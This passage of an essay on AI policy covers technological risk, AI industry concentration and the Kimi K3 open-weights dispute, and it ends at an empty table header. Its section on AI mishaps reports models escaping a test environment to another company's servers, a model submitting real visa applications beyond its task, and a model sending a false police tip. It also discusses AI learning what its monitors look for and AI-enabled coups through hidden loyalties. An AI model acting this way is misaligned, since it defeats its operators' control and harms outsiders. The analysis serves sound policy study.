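Trial and error in the market failed with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which replaced ammonia in refrigerators, because customers could not see the damage to the ozone layer. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that damage from chemistry in 1974. The United States banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978, and in 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve production, which peaked at more than a million tonnes a year. Later amendments ended production in rich countries by 1996 and elsewhere by 2010. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 state around 2066, more than 130 years after companies began selling CFCs.

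The ozone story supports Short's complaint that Wildavsky valued practical experience too highly and basic science too little. It also helped that air samples could reveal cheating from thousands of miles away. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell again. A forbidden AI training run can't be detected this way.

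Nobody proposes to learn about nuclear war by trial and error. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed well over 100,000 people, and since then governments have had to learn from tests, accidents and false alarms. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In one, in January 1961, a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had kept one of the bombs from exploding. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that the alarm was false.

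Armed forces did improve their safeguards. They fitted electronic locks to weapons, and in 1968 the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air. But secrecy slowed learning, and the public did not see the engineer's memo about North Carolina until 2013. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. The treaty limits on these weapons have been fragile, whereas dynamists often worry that limits will outlast the reasons for them. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 and the one on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and the last treaty capping American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

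Wildavsky's preference for resilience looks right for the internet and partly right for aviation. It works poorly where the people making and using a product can't see the harm, and it offers little where one failure could destroy the society that is supposed to learn from it. The timing of a limit seems to matter less than whether someone keeps checking that it is still needed.

### Discovery and scaling up

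The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey thinks that progress needs both decentralisation and bureaucracy, at different stages. In *How Progress Ends* (2025), he argues that decentralised societies are better at exploring new technologies, while hierarchies are better at producing them on a large scale. He gave examples in McKinsey's *What the history of progress and innovation tells us about disruption*. When one venture capital firm turned Google down in 1999, others invested, but a Soviet aircraft engineer whom the army had refused could try only a few more offices before his project was dead. Mass production benefits from hierarchy, because a factory would make very little if every worker questioned every procedure. Planned economies could therefore grow quickly by scaling up known or imported technology, then stagnate when something as new as the computer came along.

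Frey is writing about growth, but safety often follows the same sequence. Crash investigators who are free to follow the evidence discover that a part is cracking, and then a regulator orders every airline to replace it. Chemists working on their own initiative discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer, but stopping production took a treaty and many officials.

Postrel can accommodate some of this. She had no objection to strict procedures inside McDonald's, because customers could go elsewhere. Hierarchy is harder for her to accommodate in a government agency or treaty body that has no competitor. Frey also thinks governments must sometimes override established firms to restore competition. He says the breakup of AT&T kept the early internet from passing to a telephone monopoly when the US government released it to the public. If he is right, the permissionless internet owed a good deal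 to an assertive state. Someone could consistently want open experiment for a new technology and central administration for a mature one, and would not fit clearly into a division between people who favour openness and people who favour control.

Frey's own division does not hold in every case. Jewell points out in a review of the book that Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, did pioneering work for decades because a regulated monopoly paid for it. Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, and from 1952 AT&T licensed it to other companies, some of which did much more with it than AT&T did. A monopoly made the discovery and competitors scaled it up, the reverse of Frey's sequence.

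### What survivors can learn from surviving

All five histories come from people who survived, which can make trial and error look safer than it was. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, observed that if industry had based its chemicals on bromine instead of chlorine, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in every season, by the 1970s. Nobody had known enough to choose chlorine for that reason. In the earlier example of 1,000 risky trials, a society has a 37 per cent chance of getting through them all, and if it does, its historians will find a perfect record even though the odds were against it.

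Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not by itself show that planet-destroying events are rare. Observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far, however common such events are. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that people who rely on historical frequencies systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that would have prevented anybody from observing them.

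The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that a long historical record is a reliable guide to catastrophic risk, even though only survivors can consult it. He imagines a world where each generation faces some chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and each eruption has some chance of killing everyone. Suppose the chance of an eruption is 10 per cent and half of eruptions kill everyone. Among generations that survive, only about 5 per cent will have had an eruption (0.05 ÷ 0.95), so survivors who count eruptions seem to underestimate their frequency by about half. But a world that dangerous has only a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting 100 generations (0.95^100), so humanity's long survival is strong evidence that the chance of an eruption is below 10 per cent. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel out.

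Thomas compares two ways of studying a diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians learns nothing about the diet from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He would have learned a lot if he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100. Thomas thinks humanity's survival can be evidence like that from the second study. The blog post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* also disputes the claim that surviving the Cold War is no evidence about the risk of nuclear war.

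Thomas seems to be right that survival counts as evidence, but his result depends on a long record, and the records that matter here are short. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If the risk of a civilisation-ending war had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving this long would have been about 44 per cent, compared with about 92 per cent at 0.1 per cent a year. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by only about two to one, though the chance of such a war over the next century would be about 63 per cent at the higher rate and about 10 per cent at the lower.

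A longer record would still help only if the next technology resembled the earlier ones. Civilisation has survived thousands of inventions, which is a good reason to expect it to survive a new kind of refrigerator, but much weaker evidence that it would survive a machine that can act on its own and might become more capable than its makers.

### What AI mishaps have taught so far

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and reached another company's servers (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment*, 2026). Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) reported further disclosures and a new internal process the company was introducing for reporting such problems. In October Anthropic said that one of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but found the real one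 on a State Department website when the practice copy failed to load. The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, and the department processed none of them.

A dynamist could find this encouraging, because the failures were recoverable and developers discovered, before anything worse happened, that their controls were weaker than they had thought. It is less clear that anyone else learned much. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) argues that existing laws do not reliably make companies report such incidents or submit to an independent investigation. California officials said the July incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules do not require developers to routinely share the lessons with one another. American aviation had the same weakness in 1974, when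 United's warning did not reach other airlines.

GovAI, a think tank, recommends compulsory reporting of near misses and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Part of this began in mid-October, when three American agencies published voluntary guidance covering any significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises its operator's controls, even if no outsider is harmed. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the guidance also defines near misses and gives companies channels for reporting them. Hoefer points out that a frank report could help a plaintiff or a prosecutor as much as it helps other engineers. Aviation largely solved this problem for pilots by limiting penalties, but a company that fears a billion-dollar lawsuit may want a stronger guarantee.

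Slow detection also makes trial and error harder. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company did not notice until late September. A developer can release a new model in that time, so the old one may be out of date by the time the developer learns from the error.

Near misses with AI may also be harder to interpret than near misses with aircraft. Unlike an aircraft, an AI system might learn what its monitors look for, as in Karnofsky's story, so a fall in reports would not prove that it had become safer. Developers could test the monitors by planting known violations among a model's logs and counting how many they catch. If the monitors missed half of them, a month with few reports would be weak evidence of safety. Even if they caught every one, they might still miss kinds of violations that nobody had thought to plant.

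## Whether frontier AI development is itself decentralised

Frontier models cost so much to develop that only a handful of companies can experiment with building them. Postrel's case for trial and error assumes many independent experimenters, so that one bad guess does limited harm and a rival can show a better way. California's doughnut trade fitted this assumption because opening a shop took little capital. Anthropic, by contrast, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anyone who defends faster AI development on dynamist grounds has to explain why an industry with so few developers counts as decentralised.

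### How concentrated the industry is

The number of frontier developers depends on how far behind a company can be and still count. In July 2026 Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, ranked the best models of eight companies, five American and three Chinese, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the top four models on one capability index were closed, meaning their developers kept the weights private, and the next four were open.

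Computing power is easier to measure. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much the five best-equipped American developers were using at the end of 2025. The amounts are measured in Nvidia H100 chips, and the shares assume that the world had the equivalent of about 16 million H100s running.

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | Rough share of world total |
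|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4% |

The five together account for about 38 per cent, though the estimates are rough, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that much of the rest goes to smaller developers, open models and systems that recommend videos or choose advertisements. This is better news for a dynamist than headlines about AI giants suggest, but it may not last, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole. If they had 20 per cent today and quadrupled their stock every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80 per cent within five years.

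Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent most of what they use, sometimes from competitors. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to use one of xAI's data centres and part of another.

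Revenue is even more concentrated. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, August 2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at an annual rate of $105 billion, in a generative AI market approaching $200 billion. The six leading Chinese companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as those two.

These figures all exclude the models that companies keep for themselves, such as Mythos in April or the OpenAI models that escaped from a test in July. OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025 for research and development, and its researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling roughly every month. Anybody may be able to buy some of those agents. But outsiders can't test or copy a model they have never seen, so the lead they measure is probably smaller than the real one.

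### Competition between the leaders

Postrel did not ask for any particular number of firms. Toyota learned how to change its dies faster from a single rival, and frontier developers clearly compete. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $9 billion at the end of the year and reportedly $65 billion by the end of July 2026, by which time it had overtaken OpenAI. The comparison slightly favours Anthropic, which counts the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Money evidently does not guarantee a leading position, since DeepMind was seventh on Lambert's July list despite its parent company's wealth, which astonished him.

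This rivalry gives customers better and cheaper models, but a dynamist also wants competitors to try different things. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory makes an important advance and the others work out how to reproduce it, as happened with reasoning models and then with agents. Copying spreads good ideas quickly, but it also spreads unnoticed flaws. If every leading company trains its models in much the same way, eight companies may provide far fewer than eight independent tests of whether that method is safe.

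### Whether followers catch up

People who argue that a lead in AI cannot last usually cite open-weight models. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

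Other measurements give longer gaps. In May the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), judged DeepSeek V4 to be about eight months behind. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public benchmarks with private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that still holds, a measured lag of four months could really be seven or eight.

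The gap also depends on the skill. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in July that open models were four to seven months behind on hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). By October the best open model was still six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

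Followers can save money by inventing more efficient methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training their models on the output of the leaders' models, which the industry calls distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether all this could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power, roughly the position of many Chinese and open-model companies. It finds that distillation seemed to help most, perhaps reducing the gap several times over, but concludes that followers probably could not close it. The leaders have clever researchers too, and can copy any improvement that a follower publishes. They could also stop selling access to their best models, which would leave followers with less to distil.

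Followers catch up, but mostly to where the leaders were some months earlier. That stops a leader from charging whatever it likes for an old model. It is less reassuring to anyone worried about one company gaining power over everybody else, because such a company would use its newest model and might need only a few months.

### Who uses the models

A dynamist can reply that most invention happens after a model exists, as with Daniel Golliher's rent simulator, and that this stage is decentralised. Mozilla's examples include a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal.

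Open models already do a lot of everyday work. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported in July that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. That ranking exaggerates their share, since most Claude users, for example, don't go through OpenRouter. But companies evidently have alternatives for routine jobs such as summarising documents, and some cost far less.

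This is a good answer as long as people can keep using what they build on. Someone whose product runs on a closed model can lose access to the model overnight, as Anthropic's customers found in June when the company disabled two models in response to a government order. Someone who has downloaded a model does not have that problem. Open weights therefore fit Postrel's idea of experimenting without permission better than even a generous subscription does. But they also give the same freedom to people who should not have it, and since nobody can recall an open model, feedback about its dangers comes too late to act on.

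### Whether rules would entrench the leaders

Thierer's worry about a "regulatory moat" is reasonable where a rule has a high fixed cost. A safety review that cost $20 million would take about 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue and 20 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $100 million. But a law can exempt small companies from its heaviest duties, as California's SB 53 does. The concentration measured at the end of 2025 also arose even though the United States did not require a licence for frontier models. The main barrier to entry so far has been the price of computing power, and repealing rules would not lower it by much.

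Some rules would even hurt the leading developers. Dean Ball wrote, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced in June, that AI companies recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors match it and prices fall. A 30-day government review would use up a quarter of a four-month lead. The White House's August framework does not restrict open models after their release, so despite its faults, its reviews give followers time to catch up.

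A ban on open models is the clearest case of a rule that would entrench incumbents, because it would remove their cheapest competitors. The American government considered such a ban in July 2026.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Demand was so high that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains why a company might give such a model away. American export controls have left Chinese developers short of chips, but once the weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own machines, and Moonshot can still sell access to its own version.

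Kimi K3 was very good but not the best. Joint tests by the British and American institutes, published a week later (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), included a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, further than any earlier open model the institutes had tested. The most capable American models averaged 28.5.

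Ball, by then head of strategic futures at OpenAI, posted his reaction on 17 July. He praised the model and thought it would make the world only slightly more dangerous. But he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and said he was surprised that self-described accelerationists liked them, since free models deter investment in AI. He suspected that the real appeal was how hard open models are to govern. He expected that if open models came to dominate, the state would end up paying for AI as a public good, which he called "full AI communism" and a "dystopian hellscape". onusoz (2026) reposted it in full with the sarcastic remark that nothing speeds up progress like "crony capitalist cartels" and nothing slows it like sharing knowledge.

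Many critics pointed out that Ball works for OpenAI, which sells closed models. This is a conflict of interest, but it does not make his argument wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, considered the post entirely consistent with what Ball had said before he joined the company. Ball said he still stood by his 2024 writing in favour of open AI. He thought frontier models were approaching the point where releasing their weights would be too dangerous, but had not reached it.

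Lambert agreed that open models slow progress at the frontier, because they cut the profits that closed developers can reinvest and make those developers look less valuable to investors. He welcomed this because cheaper models spread AI through the rest of the economy, weaken the hold of any one company, and give people more time to deal with new dangers. But he did not want the best model in the world to be open, because he thought it safer for closed developers to reach each new level of ability several months before open ones.

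Kristian Stout disputed Ball's claim that open models will destroy the investment needed to reach the frontier (*Open Models, Closed Minds*, 2026). He noted that Linux, a free operating system, does many of the same things as Windows, and that companies have built large businesses on it, including much of cloud computing. If customers keep paying extra for the best model, he argued, free ones are little threat to its maker, and if they stop, they have decided that the extra quality is not worth the price. He added that the claim contradicts Ball's own view that the frontier remains valuable.

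Ball can hold both views consistently. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month above its running costs until a free model matches it. With a six-month lead, the developer makes a $1 billion profit. With a four-month lead, it loses $1 billion, even though the model may be worth far more than $5 billion to its users. Governments grant patents for a similar reason, to give inventors time to recover their costs. Linux is a weaker comparison than it looks, because volunteers and companies can improve it a little at a time, whereas someone must pay for most of a frontier training run in advance.

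The spending figures so far do not show the effect that Ball predicts. Anthropic spent more on computing in the quarter when Kimi K3 appeared than in any earlier quarter. But that is only one quarter, and nobody can tell how much investors would have offered without an open competitor.

Within a week the dispute had become a policy question. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale, and the treasury secretary threatened sanctions. Ball, Lambert and Mowshowitz doubted that distillation could explain most of Kimi K3's quality. Stout replied that banning open weights would address neither of Moonshot's alleged offences, fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips, and would give a few American companies a protected market. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

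The argument was confusing partly because the word "accelerationist" covers two wishes. Some people want the most capable AI as soon as possible, so they should want the leading companies to earn high profits and could accept there being very few such companies. Others want many people to be able to build and change AI without asking permission, so they should want open models even if the frontier moves more slowly. Nobody has to choose as long as the technology is cheap to develop. Kimi K3 forced the choice, and many self-described accelerationists seem to have cared more about independence than speed. Ball also reports that while he was in government, some of them lobbied him for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that start-ups could train models at a subsidy and give them away. If he is right, at least a few wanted open models enough to accept central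 funding for them.

Postrel defines dynamism in terms of variation, feedback and adaptation, and her definition does not mention speed. A world with a slower frontier and hundreds of modified open models has more variation than one with a fast frontier and three suppliers. A dynamist could therefore accept Ball's whole economic argument and still side with Lambert.

### Laissez-faire and the remaking of the world

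Compact raised a more basic problem for free-market supporters of AI, who oppose government interference because it tends towards central control. Some leaders of the AI industry say their product may leave much of humanity as a "permanent underclass", and many people in the industry, influenced by Bostrom, believe they are building something that could govern the world. If they are right, leaving them alone amounts to supporting a project to remake the world from the top down. One reader mocked the idea that consumers could end a computer's rule by no longer buying it.

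Compact took Ball as its main example because he had admitted that the idea of AI doing the work of the state both attracted and frightened him. Ball answered that he did not expect a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single world authority. He thought the best precedent was the Industrial Revolution, which changed the world in ways nobody could have predicted. He conceded that much of it was "done to people rather than by them" and that opposing it at the time would not have been crazy, but he said it turned out for the better.

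The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is a fair reply to part of the charge. Nobody designed that revolution, so a change can be vast and unwelcome to many people without being centrally planned. Hoping to build a machine that governs the world does not make a company able to build one, and a company with seven serious rivals cannot impose its plan on everyone.

But the reply depends on the rivals surviving. AI companies are trying to have their models help with the research that produces the next ones, which could let one company improve so quickly that the others never catch up. No mill owner in 1800 could do this with his looms. If one company did pull permanently ahead, an unplanned process would have ended in central control, and a dynamist who judges a policy only by whether the government stays out of it would not notice until it was too late.

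### The case for fewer projects

Some people who fear an AI disaster draw the opposite conclusion from the figures, that the industry is not concentrated enough. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a formal version of the argument.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety level s, its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it regards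 losing as no better than a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of the n teams then chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), capped at 1, where e is the enmity between teams and μ is the importance of skill relative to cutting corners. Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity increases. It rises with μ, because cutting corners gains a team less when skill matters more. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

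| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 80% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| μ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 20% |
| μ = 4, e = 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

Teams take the most care when they know nothing about who is ahead, since a team that knows it is behind has more reason to take risks. This complicates the case for transparency rules, although the information that matters here is about progress rather than safety. Adding teams does not always increase the danger. If enmity between teams is below about 0.14 and each team knows its own capability, three teams are slightly safer than two, because the best of three is likely to be stronger and can take more precautions.

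The model shows how competition can make careful people careless, but several of its assumptions make having few teams look safer. It assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, whereas real AI companies have repeatedly overtaken one another. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down, although a company may lose customers if its AI misbehaves. Each team makes only one choice, so it cannot learn from a competitor's accident. Most importantly, the only disaster the model includes is an AI that goes wrong. A single team would have no reason to cut corners, so it would count as perfectly safe even if it then used its AI to rule everybody else.

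### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, addresses that omission. It considers what would happen if the United States and its allies merged their companies' AGI work into one project. This merger would end the race among Western companies, but China would still compete, and might try harder against an official American project than against several private companies.

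The 2013 model can illustrate why that matters. Suppose five companies compete with an enmity of 0.3 and μ is 1. The chance of disaster is 33 per cent. If two governments with an enmity of 0.9 replace them, the chance rises to 44 per cent. The numbers are invented, but a merger could likewise reduce the number of racers and still make the race more dangerous.

Hadshar and Davidson found it hard to judge how centralising AI development in a single project would affect security. A single project would give spies fewer targets and could have military protection, but it would also be a more tempting target. They were more confident that centralising would concentrate power. When there are several companies, they can expose each other's misconduct and win over each other's unhappy customers, and the government can restrain them through regulation. With one project, the regulator and the developer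 might be the same people. They leaned against centralising for this reason, though they thought it more useful to look for safeguards that would work under either arrangement.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper for Forethought, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe three things that would help a small group seize power. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace officials and soldiers, someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. Exclusive access depends most directly on how many developers there are and how close they stay in capability. The risk of exclusive access also makes a model that a company keeps to itself more worrying than a large market share, because a company that sells its best model to everyone lets its rivals use that model to defend themselves.

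Having several projects is not automatically safer than having one, because each is another group that might try to seize power. Suppose each project has a 2 per cent chance of making an attempt, and a lone project that tried would always succeed. Five projects would make five times as many attempts on average, so they would be safer only if rivals and governments stopped more than four in five attempts. Rivals and governments might do so if they had models nearly as good as the plotters' and knew what the plotters were doing. If the plotters had a secret model a year ahead of everyone else's, the other four projects might do little to stop them.

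## Whether one axis can sort the AI camps

People who agree that several AI projects are safer than one can still disagree about whether a government should approve each new model and whether developers should be allowed to publish its weights. Calling them all dynamists hides both disagreements. Critics make the same complaint about other two-way divisions of the AI debate, such as the popular split between accelerationists, who want faster AI, and "doomers", who expect AI to end in disaster.

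### One dial for all of progress

In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that many defenders of technology behave as if society had a single dial of progress. The dial sets how easy it is to build houses, run power stations and train AI models. Someone who believes this has little reason to examine the details of an AI safety proposal, because any restriction turns the dial down. Mowshowitz was trying to explain why clever people he admired, including Andreessen, were making what he considered bad arguments about AI.

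If a country had to set one level of dynamism for everything, Mowshowitz would raise it and accept the extra danger from AI. He would much rather set the level for AI separately, so that the country could build far more houses and still be careful with its most advanced models.

His readers disagreed about how well the idea describes people. One thought it explained little about causes but was very useful for predicting what people will say. Another pointed out that most people want governments to regulate superweapons and don't count them as progress. If both are right, much of the fight over AI is about whether to class it as progress or as a superweapon. A third reader recalled that opinions on masks and vaccines took time to split into two sides during the Covid pandemic, and that many people on both sides seem to have forgotten that Donald Trump supported vaccination. This suggests that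 a single axis can result from a long argument as well as describe it.

*Bostrom Goes Unheard* makes a practical objection to choosing one overall level of concern about AI. Too little concern could get everybody killed, and too much could deprive people of AI's everyday benefits and delay advanced AI for a very long time. A level halfway between could still leave a country with weak rules for dangerous systems and needless rules for harmless ones.

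### Change without new technology

*Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an essay that credits the idea to Lewis Anslow, argues that stopping a technology does not keep society as it is, even though the word "stasis" suggests that it does. As activists opposed nuclear power, economies kept growing and burned more coal, though the activists had not set out to promote it. If AI development stopped tomorrow, people would still use today's models to spread disinformation and automate jobs, but they would lose the productivity gains from better models, which could have helped pay for a basic income.

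The essay leaves open whether stopping would be a mistake, because continuing has its own risks. But it shows that a ban on more advanced AI would be a poor way to get a settled life. Someone who supports a ban because she fears extinction may know this and expect the following decades to be turbulent.

The speed of change also complicates the division. The fishers of Alanya needed more than a decade of experiments to find a good rota, and it works partly because boats and fish don't change much from one season to the next. AI companies replace their best models within months. If a trade body takes three years to write a good standard for AI agents, people may have stopped using that kind of agent by then. Postrel's competing systems of rules therefore need conditions to stay similar long enough for people to compare the results. A dynamist could want slower AI development for this reason,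 but faster housebuilding, because its effects on a town are easier to foresee.

But rapid change causes planners at least as much trouble. A government agency that takes three years to write a standard has the same problem as the trade body, and it has no competitor that might do better.

The law scholar Frazier (2026), in *The End of the AI Binary*, calls the choice between accelerationists and doomers a false one, and his own views illustrate why. He holds posts at the Cato Institute and the Abundance Institute, which are both friendly to free markets. But in May 2026, after British tests found that unsophisticated attackers could use new models for extensive cyberattacks, he wrote that Congress should create a mandatory vetting process. He wanted the law to include an expiry date and regular reviews, because a permanent process would "calcify around yesterday's threat models".

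Four months earlier, Frazier's *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026) had called for permissionless innovation for most uses of "Boring AI", his term for systems well short of the most powerful ones. The two articles are compatible because he wants prior approval for a few models and freedom for the rest, so a single label would misdescribe part of his view. Thierer's exception for catastrophic harms has a similar structure, though he and Frazier would probably disagree about when it applies.

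### What AI ethics researchers want

AI ethics researchers mostly study the harm that existing AI systems do, especially to people with little power to object. In 2019, for example, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It ranked patients by their predicted cost. The health system spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, so black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Correcting the fault would have raised the proportion of black patients among those selected automatically from about 18 to about 47 per cent.

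A patient could not have noticed the fault, because she saw nobody's score and may not have known the program existed. The customers, hospitals and insurers, had little reason to complain. The company that made the program therefore got no ordinary market feedback, which is the main reason people in the field want testing before use.

The best-known American statement of this programme is the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022). The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026) names Alondra Nelson, a social scientist, as its architect. The Blueprint, which had no legal force, recommends that developers test automated systems before deployment, consult affected communities, allow independent evaluation and keep monitoring the results. If a test goes badly, the right decision may be not to use the system. People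 should also receive an explanation of decisions about them and, where appropriate, be able to deal with a human instead.

Some of this resembles David Kessler's rule for breast implants, under which the maker has to demonstrate safety first. But independent evaluation and explanations also make criticism easier, which Postrel wanted dynamist rules to protect. Criticism can bring quick changes. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program was wrong about more than a third of darker-skinned women, while none was wrong about more than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The companies soon released more accurate versions.

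The field's other main concern is corporate power. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter ignored harms already under way, including worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also objected to the idea that society must adapt to whatever companies decide to build.

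Many ethics researchers think that talk of extinction helps AI companies. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), co-written by Luke Thorburn, lists several possible benefits, such as easier recruitment, more investment and friendlier regulation. Some critics go further and say the companies promote the fear for profit. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers them with a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. He adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies.

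This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, but they may still gain from it, since a sincere warning can also attract investors.

Preliminary evidence points against another common complaint, that worries about extinction take attention away from present harms. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) reports one experiment in which people who had first read about AI safety concerns became more willing to support work on the problems that ethics researchers study.

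Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who sympathises mainly with the safety side, also asked how ethics researchers, safety researchers and accelerationists would divide if two had to join against the third. He found that people have proposed all three alliances. In a public debate in June 2023, the ethics researcher Melanie Mitchell and the accelerationist Yann LeCun argued together that AI poses no existential risk. Häggström himself would group ethics researchers with safety researchers, because both want companies to take more care. Émile Torres, a critic from the ethics side, groups safety researchers with accelerationists, because both grew out of the same techno-optimist movements and might welcome superintelligence if they thought it was safe.

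One axis cannot produce all three alliances. If three groups are placed along a line, a single cut can separate the group at either end from the other two, but it cannot separate the middle group from both of the others. The alliances differ because they answer different questions: whether AI could kill everyone, whether somebody should restrain the companies now, and whether superintelligence is desirable.

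### Six questions about a policy

Postrel's axis combines at least six choices that policymakers have to make. The table compares six camps' positions on these choices, using one main text for each camp. MIRI's draft treaty represents advocates of a halt, and Anthropic's proposal for a limited power to block releases represents safety researchers who work with the laboratories.

A statement by the French company Mistral represents open-weight accelerationists. After a safety report that it thought penalised open models, Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that businesses using its models can build in their own safety controls. It also warned against "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". The closest match for accelerationists who favour closed laboratories is Dean Ball's July 2026 post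 about Kimi K3, together with his plan for private standard-setters, although he might reject the label. Boyd's essay for the American Enterprise Institute represents social conservatives.

Members of each camp disagree with one another, and a company's proposals usually serve its own interests. Some of the answers are inferences from texts that do not address the question directly.

| Camp and text | Approval before or after release? | One body or many? | Narrow or general rule? | Can people reverse it? | Does it prescribe an end state? | Who holds the most capable systems? |
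|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
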